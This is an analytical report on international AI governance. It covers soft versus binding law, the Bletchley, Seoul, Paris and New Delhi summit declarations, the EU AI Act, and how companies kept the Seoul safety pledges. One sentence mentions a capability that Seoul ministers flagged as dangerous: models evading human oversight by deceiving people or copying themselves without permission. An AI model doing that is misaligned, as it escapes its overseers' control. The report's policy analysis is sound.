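# International AI governance after the Bletchley and Seoul summits: coordination among states and the role of the EU AI Act

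## Soft law, binding law and what an international regime is

International AI governance is the body of agreements, laws and institutions through which governments try to steer artificial intelligence across borders. It grew quickly after November 2023, when the British government hosted the first global summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. Further summits in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi produced mostly declarations and voluntary pledges. Over the same years, the European Union passed the AI Act, a law that also applies to companies outside the EU when they place AI on its market. *The AI Governance Arms Race* (Csernatoni, 2024) describes the outcome as a mosaic, most of it voluntary and hard to enforce across borders. To judge whether these measures form an international regime, we need to know which of them create duties, and for whom.

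### Soft law and binding law

Soft law means declarations, pledges, codes and standards that state expectations but create no legal duty. Binding law means statutes, EU regulations and ratified treaties, which create legal duties even when poorly enforced. The labelling rules in *IntLawNER* (2026), a dataset for training software to read international-law texts, classify a text by whether states concluded it as a binding agreement under international law, whatever its title. Some "declarations" meet that test, but the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 does not, because the UN General Assembly adopted it as a declaration rather than a binding agreement.

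A communiqué is the plainest form of soft law. On 22 September 1985 the finance ministers of the United States, Japan, West Germany, France and Britain issued the Plaza Communiqué, in which they said they wanted a weaker dollar. No parliament ratified it and no court could have enforced it. The dollar fell steeply over the next two years, although it had begun falling some months before the ministers met.

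By contrast, an EU regulation needs no further national law to take effect, as *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues, 2026) points out. It binds private companies as well as governments, and individuals can rely on it in ordinary courts. The General Data Protection Regulation of 2016 and the AI Act are both EU regulations.

A treaty binds only the states that ratify it, and those states usually have to pass laws of their own before it affects a company. Ratification can take a long time. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties opened for signature in May 1969 and entered into force in January 1980, once thirty-five states had ratified it. In 2005, states adopted an annex on liability for environmental damage in Antarctica, but it had not entered into force two decades later (van Elteren, 2026, *Decisions at the end of the world*). The Council of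 Europe's treaty on AI opened for signature in September 2024, and Golpayegani and colleagues found that no signatory had ratified it by March 2026.

Many scholars think dividing texts into binding and non-binding is too crude. Shaffer and Pollack (2010), in *Hard vs. Soft Law*, use three dimensions from earlier work in political science: whether a text creates an obligation, how precise it is, and whether it gives a third party the power to interpret and enforce it. A binding treaty is still soft in one respect if it is so vague that each state may do as it likes. They accept that a judge has to treat a text as either binding or not, but argue that negotiators have a wider choice. In this report, "soft" and "binding" refer to a text's legal status, while precision and outside enforcement show how much it demands in practice.

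### Regimes and regime complexes

A regime is broader than any single text. The standard definition, from *Structural Causes and Regime Consequences* (Krasner, 1982), is a set of principles, norms, rules and decision-making procedures around which actors' expectations converge on one subject. The regime for Antarctica includes all four. One principle is that the continent should serve peace and science. One norm, or general standard of conduct, is that states assert no new territorial claims while the Antarctic Treaty lasts. Rules are more specific than norms, such as the requirement that states begin a review of each protected area's management plan at least every five years. The decision-making procedure is consensus, so any one government can block a decision.

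Krasner distinguishes regimes from agreements, which are often one-off bargains. Under a regime, states give up some short-term advantage because they expect others to do the same later. The definition does not require a treaty, so governments could in principle build a regime from soft law if they came to rely on one another's conduct. A treaty that changed nobody's expectations would not create one. Susan Strange, who contributed to the volume Krasner edited, doubted that the concept was useful. She argued that such arrangements collapse as soon as bargaining power or perceived national interest shifts, so power and interest are enough to explain the behaviour. Her objection suggests testing AI commitments by whether they survive a change of government in a major state.

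Several regimes often cover the same subject. Kal Raustiala and David Victor coined the term "regime complex" for overlapping institutions with none ranked above the others. Their example was plant genetic resources, where rules on intellectual property, environmental protection, agriculture and trade all apply. Shaffer and Pollack describe how governments in that situation take an issue to whichever body suits them, and sometimes create a conflicting rule in one body to weaken a rule made in another.

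By most accounts, AI already has a regime complex. In *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026) compare fifteen instruments and institutions and cite an earlier inventory of more than a hundred. According to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), some researchers consider a single global institution infeasible for now and would rather strengthen the existing complex. It is much less clear whether AI also has a regime in Krasner's sense.

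### Why states coordinate on AI

A company can train an AI model in one country, run it on servers in another and sell access almost everywhere. If it publishes the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), anyone can copy them, and no government can recall the copies.

Harm from AI can also cross borders. If criminals used a model from California to attack a hospital in Portugal, the government with the most direct power over the developer would not be the one that answers to the patients. The Bletchley declaration warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" (quoted in Natorski, 2025, *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*), and harm on that scale would be unlikely to stay in the developer's country.

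Governments also fear that they will lose industry if they act alone. In a simple model with invented numbers, two states each choose strict or lax rules for AI developers. If both are strict, each gets a payoff of 3; if both are lax, each gets 1. If only one is strict, the lax state attracts the firms and gets 4, and the strict state gets 0. Each state does better by being lax whatever the other does (4 rather than 3 if the other is strict, 1 rather than 0 if the other is lax). Both therefore end up with 1 when they could have had 3. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and the usual remedy is an agreement with monitoring and penalties for cheating.

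Shaffer and Pollack think international lawyers rely too heavily on this game, because it leaves out disputes over who gains most from cooperating. Suppose instead that two states both want a common way of testing models, but each prefers its own. The state whose method is adopted gets 3, the other gets 2, and without a common method both get 0. Choosing a method is hard, but once they have chosen, neither has a reason to leave, so they need little policing. A declaration may be enough to settle this kind of choice, but it gives a state little protection against a neighbour that loosens its rules to attract firms.

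Krasner observes that regimes have no role where each state cares only about its lead over the others, and that security affairs come closer to this than trade does. Whether a regime can help govern advanced AI therefore depends largely on whether the United States and China see the technology mainly as a shared hazard or as a contest. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) also describes governments and companies as still divided over what the risks are, which safeguards those risks require and who should set them.

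### Why a state may prefer soft law

Lipson (1991), in *Why are some international agreements informal?*, argues that states choose informal agreements because they are quick to conclude, can be kept secret, need no ratification and are easy to change or abandon. Such agreements can also deal with very important matters. The United States and the Soviet Union, for example, used one to end the Cuban missile crisis. Secrecy matters little for summit declarations, which governments publish. Speed and ease of exit matter more, since a text on AI may be out of date before a treaty could enter into force.

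The drawback of informal commitments is ambiguity about what each side has promised. Lipson discusses the example of SALT II in his notes. The United States signed this nuclear arms treaty with the Soviet Union in 1979 but never ratified it. In March 1981 the State Department announced that the United States would not undercut the treaty if the Soviet Union also refrained. President Reagan continued to attack the treaty, saying in May 1982 that it "simply legitimizes an arms race". Later that month he confirmed the commitment, but left open which parts the United States would observe. By the middle of the decade each side was accusing the other of violations. The arrangement kept some limits in place for years without a Senate vote, but neither Congress nor the courts had to respect it.

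Binding law makes a promise more credible, as Shaffer and Pollack explain, because breaking it does more damage to a state's reputation and sometimes brings sanctions. It can give people within a country a statute to invoke, and it can set up bodies that fill gaps in the text and monitor compliance. But governments bargain longer and harder over it, and they find it difficult to amend. Defenders of soft law add that states will promise more when they need not worry about enforcement. A sceptic would reply that such promises are easy to make and so mean little. Darapaneni and colleagues remark in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) that soft law gives a state that will not legislate a venue where it can appear to govern.

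States tend to choose binding law when cooperation would bring large benefits and cheating would do serious damage, and soft law when the facts are uncertain and changing. Advanced AI meets all of these conditions, so the literature does not yield a clear recommendation, and a government can reasonably defend either choice.

### Three routes from soft law to binding law

Soft law matters more if it later hardens, and there are three ways in which it can.

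A legislature can copy text from soft law into binding law. Darapaneni and colleagues note that the AI Act uses the definition of "AI system" from a non-binding recommendation by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy democracies. Copying a definition is a modest step because the legislature still has to decide what duties to attach to it.

**A regulator can treat following a voluntary code or standard as evidence of compliance.** In the strongest version, the law grants a "presumption of conformity". A company that follows the document is treated as meeting its legal duty unless someone shows otherwise. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) counts a voluntary code only if it creates such a presumption for a duty already in force, which excludes codes written in anticipation of a future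 law. A law can also name a technical standard directly, which *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) calls incorporation by reference. In a weaker version, a court may treat a company's published safety report as evidence that the company took due care.

Soft law can become binding when a treaty adopts it. States turned much of the content of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights into two treaties, which the General Assembly adopted in 1966 and which entered into force in 1976, twenty-eight years after the declaration. *International Agreements on AI Safety* cites two scholars, Klein and Patrick, who hope that today's non-binding agreements on AI could likewise prepare the way for later ones.

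Antarctic governance offers an unusually complete record of how often soft law hardens into binding law. Since 1995 its governing meetings have adopted both binding Measures and non-binding Resolutions. Van Elteren traced how 793 instruments from 1961 to 2025 amended, replaced or retired one another, and found no case since 1995 in which a Resolution became a binding Measure. Of the 243 actions that amended, replaced or retired a Measure, 239 came from another Measure. This is a reason not to assume that soft law becomes binding with time, but not a strong one for AI. Some 97% of the Measures concern particular sites, such as protected areas, so many Resolutions were probably never candidates to become Measures. Tracing formal links would also miss ideas that delegates borrowed from a Resolution without citing it.

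Shaffer and Pollack argue that governments also sometimes use soft law to undermine a binding rule they dislike, by promoting it in another forum. Their main example is the dispute between the United States and the EU over genetically modified food. They expect soft and binding law to support each other where powerful states agree, and to conflict where those states disagree about who should bear the costs and have several forums to choose from. AI governance already has several forums, so whether its soft law becomes binding depends largely on whether the United States, the EU and China can agree.

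### Models and training compute

A **general-purpose AI model** is one that can perform many different tasks and that companies can build into many products. The term comes from the AI Act, which distinguishes the model from the AI systems that contain it. A bank's customer-service chatbot and a law firm's search tool may run on the same model. A flaw in that model affects both, and neither the bank nor the law firm may be able to find it. The Act therefore puts some duties on the model's provider, the company that develops it and places it on the market.

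A **frontier model** is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so the models that qualify change. OpenAI's GPT-4 was a frontier model when governments met at Bletchley, but had stopped being one long before the end of 2026. A pledge about "frontier" models therefore does not go out of date, but people can disagree about which companies it covers.

**Training compute** is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A common estimate for most language models is C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data. A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens needs about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Regulators like the measure because a company can calculate it before anyone tests the model. The AI Act presumes that a model trained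 with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, meaning a potential for large-scale harm. Training compute is only a rough guide to capability, because better training methods can produce a more capable model with the same compute, and developers can also improve results by letting a finished model work longer on each question.

### Chronology and the questions asked of each case

Darapaneni and colleagues give most of the following dates.

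- **November 2023:** Governments at the Bletchley Park summit issue a declaration on AI safety.
- **May 2024:** At the Seoul summit, sixteen companies sign voluntary safety commitments.
- **August 2024:** The EU's AI Act enters into force.
- **5 September 2024:** The Council of Europe opens its AI treaty for signature.
- **February 2025:** The United States and the United Kingdom decline to sign the Paris summit's declaration.
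- **August 2025:** The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models begin to apply.
- **26 August 2025:** The UN General Assembly creates a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI.
- **February 2026:** More than eighty states and organisations, among them the United States and China, endorse the New Delhi Declaration.
- **July 2026:** The EU postpones the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, to December 2027 and August 2028.
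- **16 July 2026:** Twenty-nine countries sign the agreement founding the World AI Cooperation Organisation, which China proposed, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026).
- **September 2026:** A coalition of 21 countries, without the United States or China, calls for stronger oversight of the most powerful AI systems, according to The Hague Insider's *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia push for tougher AI* (2026).

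The same five questions apply to each instrument. Does it bind governments, companies or nobody? What does it require, and is the wording precise enough for an outsider to judge compliance? Who checks? Does a breach lead to a fine, exclusion from a market, bad publicity or nothing? What has happened so far?

A party can comply with a rule that did not change its behaviour. Sulphur dioxide emissions fell in the countries that joined the Helsinki Protocol of 1985, but according to research that van Elteren cites, the fall cannot be attributed to the protocol. Similarly, a company that publishes a safety report after promising one has kept its promise, but it may have planned to publish the report anyway.

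## What states agreed at Bletchley, Seoul and the later summits

Governments held four AI summits between November 2023 and February 2026, and Switzerland will host a fifth in June 2027. All four ended in non-binding declarations, which differ considerably in how precise they are, which governments endorsed them and what they led to.

### Bletchley Park, November 2023

The British government invited a fairly small group of countries to the first summit, on 1 and 2 November 2023. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States, China, India, Brazil, Saudi Arabia, Kenya and Nigeria. New Zealand joined the declaration in October 2024.

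The declaration is mostly about frontier models, though it also covers some narrower systems that could cause harm. The signatories distinguished deliberate misuse from problems of control, where a model does not act as people intend, and they were most worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They warned of catastrophic harm, "either deliberate or unintentional", but gave no probability or time frame. By signing, China and the United States both accepted that the harm could be unintentional, and therefore that keeping models away from criminals and enemies would not remove the danger.

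Each government kept almost complete freedom over how to respond. The shared agenda was to build a common scientific understanding of the risks and "respective risk-based policies", meaning that each country writes its own. The signatories accepted that their approaches might differ with "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks", a phrase that occurs twice. "As appropriate" or "where appropriate" occurs five times, once directly before "act". The signatories assigned developers a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, but only encouraged them to be open about how they measure and reduce dangerous capabilities.

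Few, if any, government actions would clearly breach the Bletchley Declaration. Its only commitment that an outsider could easily check was that the signatories would meet again in 2024, which they did in Seoul.

### Seoul, May 2024

South Korea and the United Kingdom co-hosted the second summit, which produced two political texts on successive days, with different signatories. The Australian government has published both, with an annex, under the title *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024).

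Leaders issued the Seoul Declaration on 21 May. Its signatories were the G7 countries (the United States, Japan, Germany, the United Kingdom, France, Italy and Canada), Australia, South Korea, Singapore and the EU. They described safety, innovation and inclusivity as "interrelated goals", took note of the safety pledges that sixteen companies made at the summit, and supported the new AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models. In the annex, they wrote that cooperation among the institutes "may include" steps such as sharing information about models and monitoring incidents.

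Ministers from 27 countries and the EU issued the Seoul Ministerial Statement the next day. Brazil, China and Ireland had signed at Bletchley but did not sign this statement, while Mexico and New Zealand were new signatories. India signed the ministers' text but not the leaders', and China signed neither.

The ministers went into much more detail on safety than anyone had at Bletchley. They described two kinds of model capability that could pose severe risks: giving meaningful help to non-state actors who want chemical or biological weapons, and evading human oversight, for example by deceiving people or by copying itself without permission.

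The ministers also planned to identify risk thresholds, levels set in advance beyond which a model would be too dangerous without extra safeguards. For example, testers might ask a model questions about making a pathogen and measure how much further novices get with its help than without it. A threshold would set how large that difference could be before the developer had to add protections or hold the model back. A usable threshold needs a description of the capability, a test and a consequence, and the ministers had begun to describe the capabilities.

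For the rest, the ministers planned to work with companies, civil society and academics "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the next summit, in France, almost nine months later. Even if they had fulfilled this plan completely, they would still have had to agree on a proposal, and they named nobody to write one.

The summits produced no agreed thresholds. Neither the declaration from the French summit in February 2025 nor the one from New Delhi a year later contains any. The closest legal equivalent is the EU AI Act's threshold for training compute, but this is one jurisdiction's rule and does not measure capability directly. European legislators had also settled it before the Seoul summit. Many leading companies have written capability thresholds into their own safety frameworks, so developers still largely decide how much danger is acceptable.

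The ministers were arguably too early. They acknowledged in the same paragraph that they needed more data, and a bad threshold backed by twenty-seven governments might have been hard to correct. This seems a fair defence of missing the first deadline, but it does less to explain why governments did not set another at either of the next two summits.

### Paris, February 2025

France and India chaired the third meeting, the AI Action Summit. The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) counted 58 countries that had signed the summit's declaration on the closing day, and a later list has 61. China, which had not joined the Seoul texts, signed the declaration, as did the EU and the African Union Commission. The United States and the United Kingdom did not sign it.

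The signatories called for a "global dialogue" on governance, wider access to the technology and less "market concentration". They also wanted AI to be sustainable "for people and the planet". The text mentions safety mainly as part of a list of qualities AI should have: "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy". The signatories commended the work done at Bletchley and Seoul but set no new task to follow from it.

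Before the summit, a working group spent seven months looking for points of consensus. According to its chairs, Singh and Verdier, in *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*, the group consisted of 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil society organisations. It set out to map the fields in which AI needs governing, from technical standards to public policy. Such a map is useful preparation for an agreement but does not commit the participants to one.

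According to Reuters, the American government did not immediately explain its refusal to sign, and a spokesperson for the British prime minister said that Britain would sign only what was in its national interest. The British government later said that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did too little on national security. The American vice-president, JD Vance, had warned the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry. If his speech reflected the American government's reasons for refusing, they differed from Britain's, and a firmer text on security might have persuaded Britain to sign while making the United States less likely to do so.

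President Trump had taken office three weeks earlier. The Biden administration had signed at Bletchley and Seoul, but nothing in either text made it hard for its successor to change course. This fits Susan Strange's argument that international arrangements last only as long as the interests behind them.

### New Delhi, February 2026

The United States and the United Kingdom were again among the endorsers at the fourth meeting, the AI Impact Summit. The Embassy of India, Belgrade's copy of the *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) lists 87 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. Counts vary slightly with the date. News On AIR's *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026) gave 88 endorsements just after the summit, and Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* gives 91. The embassy's list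 includes China, Russia, Ukraine, Iran and Israel, which rarely all endorse the same political text.

The declaration has seven themes, which the hosts called chakras: access to AI resources, economic growth, trusted AI, science, social empowerment, skills, and energy efficiency. Under each, the signatories took note of a platform, charter or set of principles. The Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI is meant to widen access to basic AI resources, and the Global AI Impact Commons is meant to help countries copy one another's successful uses of AI. Taking note of a document commits a government to very little, and the word "voluntary" occurs ten times in the declaration.

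The words "safety", "risk" and "frontier" do not appear in the text. In the closest passage, on "secure and trusted AI", the signatories recognised the importance of security, technical solutions and "industry-led voluntary measures", and welcomed a shared collection of tools and benchmarks that anyone may use. They set no deadline in any of the seven areas.

| Summit | Signatories | Main commitments | Body or deadline created | What governments delivered |
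|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China; New Zealand later | Study frontier risks together; build separate national policies | Scientific report; another summit in 2024 | Interim report before Seoul; UK safety institute; Seoul summit on time |
| Seoul, leaders, May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU; not China | Cooperate on the science of AI safety | International network of safety institutes | First network meeting in San Francisco, November 2024 |
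| Seoul, ministers, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU; not China | Identify risk thresholds with companies and others | Threshold proposals before the Paris summit | No agreed thresholds at Paris or New Delhi |
| Paris, February 2025 | 58 countries on the day, including China; not the US or UK | Open, inclusive and sustainable AI; global dialogue | No deadline on frontier safety | Map of governance fields by the working group |
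| New Delhi, February 2026 | 87 countries, the EU and one UN agency, including the US, UK and China | Wider access to AI, skills and scientific cooperation | Voluntary charters and platforms; no deadline | Voluntary principles and playbooks; investment pledges outside the text |

### Did the summits drift away from safety?

Critics often say the summits began by addressing the dangers of advanced AI and ended up promoting investment and access. Organisers sometimes describe the same change as progress. Point Zero Forum's *From Bletchley to Geneva*, an announcement for a conference panel, describes a "cautious declaration of frontier risk" at Bletchley, a "bold pivot to inclusion and action" in Paris and a "sweeping ambition" in New Delhi.

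The wording largely supports the critics on safety. In the Bletchley text, "safety" occurs 12 times, "risk" 18 times (including "risks" and "risk-based") and "frontier" 8 times. None of these words appears in the New Delhi text, which is somewhat shorter, but not nearly enough to account for the difference. At Bletchley, governments also looked forward to "future international AI Safety Summits", but no later meeting has carried that title.

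The sharp break came in Paris, although the agenda had already broadened in Seoul. There, six months after Bletchley, leaders put innovation and inclusivity beside safety. The ministers in Seoul still wrote the most specific passages on dangerous capabilities in the series. Their statement has six numbered paragraphs on safety, four on innovation and three on inclusivity. A broad agenda can therefore include serious work on safety.

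The investment pledges at the later summits came in announcements made around the meetings, not in the declarations. President Macron used the Paris summit to announce €109 billion of investment in French AI. According to NewsX's *What Is Delhi AI Declaration*, India's technology minister put the infrastructure commitments made in New Delhi at more than $250 billion. The New Delhi declaration does not use the word "investment", although the Bletchley declaration had cited the acceleration of investment as one reason for urgency. The later declarations gave more attention to access, which had been a minor theme at Bletchley, where signatories mentioned the digital divide and help for developing countries.

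Defenders of the broader agenda reply that it brought in more countries. About three times as many endorsed the New Delhi text as the Bletchley one. Wider participation matters because a model built elsewhere may harm a country that has no AI companies. That country's government has little reason to attend a meeting about thresholds for other countries' products, but it may well attend one about computing power, training and local languages. Its officials might then also take part in work on safety.

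I find this reply only partly convincing.

The British government kept its guest list short, so the number of signatories at Bletchley reflects invitations as well as willingness to sign. The breadth of the texts also doesn't explain which ones the two leading AI powers, the United States and China, signed. The only declarations both countries have signed are those from Bletchley, which focused most on safety of the four summits, and New Delhi, which focused least. China did not sign the broader texts in Seoul, and the United States did not sign the broader text in Paris. A long list of signatories is also easy to assemble when the text requires so little of them.

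By late 2026 some governments were discussing frontier risks again, but outside the main summit series. On 9 November 2026 President Macron hosted talks that around fifty people attended in person or online. The Élysée published the resulting statement as the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), and the Dutch government published it as the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). Its signatories wrote that frontier models "transcend national borders" and that no state, company or international organisation could manage all the risks alone. According to Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities* (2026), Macron said the participants backed independent public assessments of advanced models, faster sharing of alerts about serious incidents, and accountability for developers.

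OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed the Paris Call and promised shutdown mechanisms, according to *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026). CeSIA, a French AI safety group, objected that the call lacks a means of enforcement.

Two weeks later Barbados and the United Nations held a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) reported that 17 states and 10 developers supported the Paris Call, and that 32 states and the European Commission supported a separate call by Norway and Finland for control of frontier models. The hosts wanted to discuss a framework for managing AI risk, with independent oversight, that countries could use to build their own safety arrangements. The UN envoy Amandeep Singh Gill stressed that it was neither a treaty nor regulation, and the hosts did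 not plan to negotiate an outcome.

Gill also said that high-income countries have 500 teams for responding to computer security incidents while low-income countries have six, which supports the case for a broad agenda. For a government without such a team, access to expertise is itself a safety measure, so the contrast between safety and access can be exaggerated. The signatories of the New Delhi declaration could have included this point, but they described access mainly as a way to achieve growth and social benefit.

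### What summits can do without legal force

Summits give governments a target date for showing results. Ministers in Seoul looked forward to seeing the final version of the scientific report on advanced AI, and proposals for risk thresholds, before the Paris summit. The report came out in January 2025, a few weeks before the summit, but governments never agreed on thresholds.

The difference probably lies in who had to act. The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired the report, and he and a team of writers could finish it without any government changing its policy. Agreeing on thresholds required many governments to accept a limit that might one day apply to their own companies. A deadline can speed up work that people are already able and willing to do, but it seems much less effective at producing agreement where interests conflict.

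Summits also prompt announcements. After Bletchley, a British minister told the UK Parliament that the government had used the run-up to the summit to press leading companies to publish their safety policies, and had launched its own safety institute. At the Seoul summit, South Korea pledged to create its own institute, and plans emerged for the San Francisco meeting of institutes, according to the Korea Economic Institute's *Major Commitments Launched at the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). These are real results, though some might have happened without the summits. That caution applies even more to investment pledges, since companies have an obvious reason to hold good news until a summit, when it will get more press coverage.

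Regular meetings also help. Governments had already agreed at Bletchley who would host next, according to a UK government press release (2023), so officials knew they would have to face one another again. But nobody at these summits is responsible for checking what became of each promise in the previous declaration, so ministers did not have to explain themselves when they let the threshold deadline pass.

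Governments and officials still set deadlines. After Bridgetown, Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) reported a new one from UN Secretary-General António Guterres, which has no more legal force than the ministers' deadline had.

### Preparations for Geneva, June 2027

Switzerland's president confirmed in New Delhi that Geneva would host the next summit and that the United Arab Emirates would host the following one in 2028, as Swissinfo (2026) reported. The Swiss government announced the dates of the Geneva summit, 21 and 22 June 2027, at a UN meeting on AI governance in Geneva in July 2026.

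The theme of the 2027 Geneva summit is "Bridging Innovation and Trust". *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), a page from BAKOM, the Swiss communications office, lists two priorities: AI as a driver of prosperity for all, and its "trustworthy, responsible and safe use". Safety is back in the wording, but it now applies to the use of AI. At Bletchley, governments put the heaviest responsibility on the companies that develop the most powerful models. A summit about use could easily focus instead on the hospitals, banks and ministries that buy them.

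The agenda for the 2027 Geneva summit can still change. Swiss officials took part in a consultation in spring 2026 that drew 55 written submissions, according to ICT4Peace's *Geneva 2027 AI Summit Roadmap* (2026), and further preparatory events will run until the summit. The government has appointed Fabiola Gianotti, who led the physics laboratory CERN until 2025, to shape the programme and bring in participants. According to the Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), the main event will cost about 6 million Swiss francs, and sponsors may not influence the agenda or the political outcome. This rule is useful because the sponsors may include AI companies, whose governance is under discussion.

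The Swiss environment and communications minister, Albert Rösti, wants the Geneva summit to include developing countries and to connect rule-making more closely with science and practical use, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026). He also wants governance to be operational. At a workshop described in the Global Network Initiative's *Collective Stewardship*, groups from five regions discussed which accountability mechanisms would make summit commitments meaningful. In a November 2026 column in *Parldigi direkt*, the Swiss member of parliament Gerhard Andrey argued that the Geneva summit must produce results and not just a nice group photograph.

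One modest way to do so would be to revive the task ministers set themselves in Seoul, this time with a named author and a deadline. The 2028 summit in the United Arab Emirates would be a natural date.

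## The Seoul company pledges and the G7 reporting framework

At the Seoul summit, sixteen AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced on 21 May 2024. The companies promised to set their own risk thresholds. Ministers at the summit also planned to identify thresholds. The commitments are soft law, like the summit declarations, but they are more precise than most of the promises governments made to one another. They also had a deadline, and anyone could check whether a company had met it.

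### What the companies promised

The first signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu AI. Each undertook to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit of February 2025, setting out how it would handle severe risks. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) has the full text, in which the companies made eight numbered promises:

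- Clause I: assess a model's risks throughout its life, always before deployment and "as appropriate" before and during training.
- Clause II: set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without safeguards, monitor how close each model is to them, and explain how the company chose them.
- Clause III: describe the safeguards that will keep risks within the thresholds, including security for unreleased model weights.
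- Clause IV: set out what the company will do if a model reaches a threshold and, "in the extreme", not develop or deploy the model at all.
- Clause V: keep investing in the ability to do all this.
- Clause VI: assign staff, responsibilities and resources to it.
- Clause VII: report publicly on progress, except where this would increase risk or reveal too much commercially sensitive information, and share more with trusted bodies such as the home government.
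- Clause VIII: explain how outsiders take part in assessing risks and checking compliance, "if at all".

Clause IV is the most demanding. Suppose a company sets its threshold for intolerable risk at a model that can break into a well-defended corporate network without human help. If tests show that its new model can do this, the company must add safeguards until the risk falls below the threshold. If no safeguards are good enough, it must shelve the model.

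The company itself judges whether the remaining risk is low enough. In the opening paragraph, the signatories also reserved the right to change their approaches, "as detailed in paragraphs I-VIII", provided they published their reasons. The promise not to deploy is in one of those paragraphs, so a company can arguably withdraw that promise and still honour the commitments as a whole, as long as it explains why.

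### Who published a framework

Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI signed on 7 February 2025, days before the deadline, as MLex (2025) reported. That brought the total to twenty companies, twelve of which have published frameworks for severe risks. According to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu had published nothing. IBM had summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts eight companies that broke the promise, which matches METR's list if the IBM and Samsung documents are excluded. The eight include all three Chinese signatories, but also companies from France, the United States and the United Arab Emirates.

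The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, graded the sixteen original signatories just after the deadline and found that ten had not publicly fulfilled every part of the pledge. Six received an F, and the highest grade was Anthropic's B-. Meta was among the ten even though it had published a framework, so publishing one was not enough to satisfy the graders.

Mistral and Zhipu (by then called Z.ai) had still not published frameworks more than a year later, when the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) stopped collecting evidence in June 2026.

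### What the frameworks commit companies to

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the twelve published frameworks on 65 weighted criteria taken from risk management in older industries such as aviation and nuclear power. On each criterion, a framework scored 0% if it never mentioned the practice and 100% if its treatment was exemplary, and commitments worded "we will" scored higher than those worded "we may consider". The median total was 18%. A company that adopted the best provision among the twelve for each criterion would have scored 54%, so the immaturity of the field can't fully explain the low scores.

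This benchmark is stricter than the pledge, so a score of 18% doesn't mean that a company kept 18% of its promises. But some of the criteria correspond to clauses in the pledge. The companies did fairly well on clause IV, with ten of the twelve scoring at least 50% for explaining how they decide whether to proceed with a model. They did badly on clause II, in which the signatories had agreed that it should be possible to assess whether a threshold has been breached. Every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would accept, and many relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable". No company promised to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference.

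The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks from AI, asked seven outside experts to grade nine companies on 37 indicators, four of which concern safety frameworks. The experts found that several companies had published fuller frameworks, but that these sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides.

| Signatory | Framework for severe risks | Score from Stelling and colleagues, 2025 | Framework grade from Future of Life Institute, 2026 |
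|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Published | 34% | B- |
| OpenAI | Published | 33% | C+ |
| G42 | Published | 24% | Not graded |
| Meta | Published | 21% | C- |
| Google DeepMind | Published | 20% | C |
| Microsoft | Published | 18% | Not graded |
| Amazon | Published | 18% | Not graded |
| xAI | Published | 16% | D |
| Nvidia | Published | 16% | Not graded |
| Magic | Published | 11% | Not graded |
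| Naver | Published | 10% | Not graded |
| Cohere | Published | 8% | Not graded |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | None | Not scored | D- |
| Mistral | None | Not scored | F |
| 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Technology Innovation Institute | None found in 2025 | Not scored | Not graded |
| IBM, Samsung | Other documents only | Not scored | Not graded |

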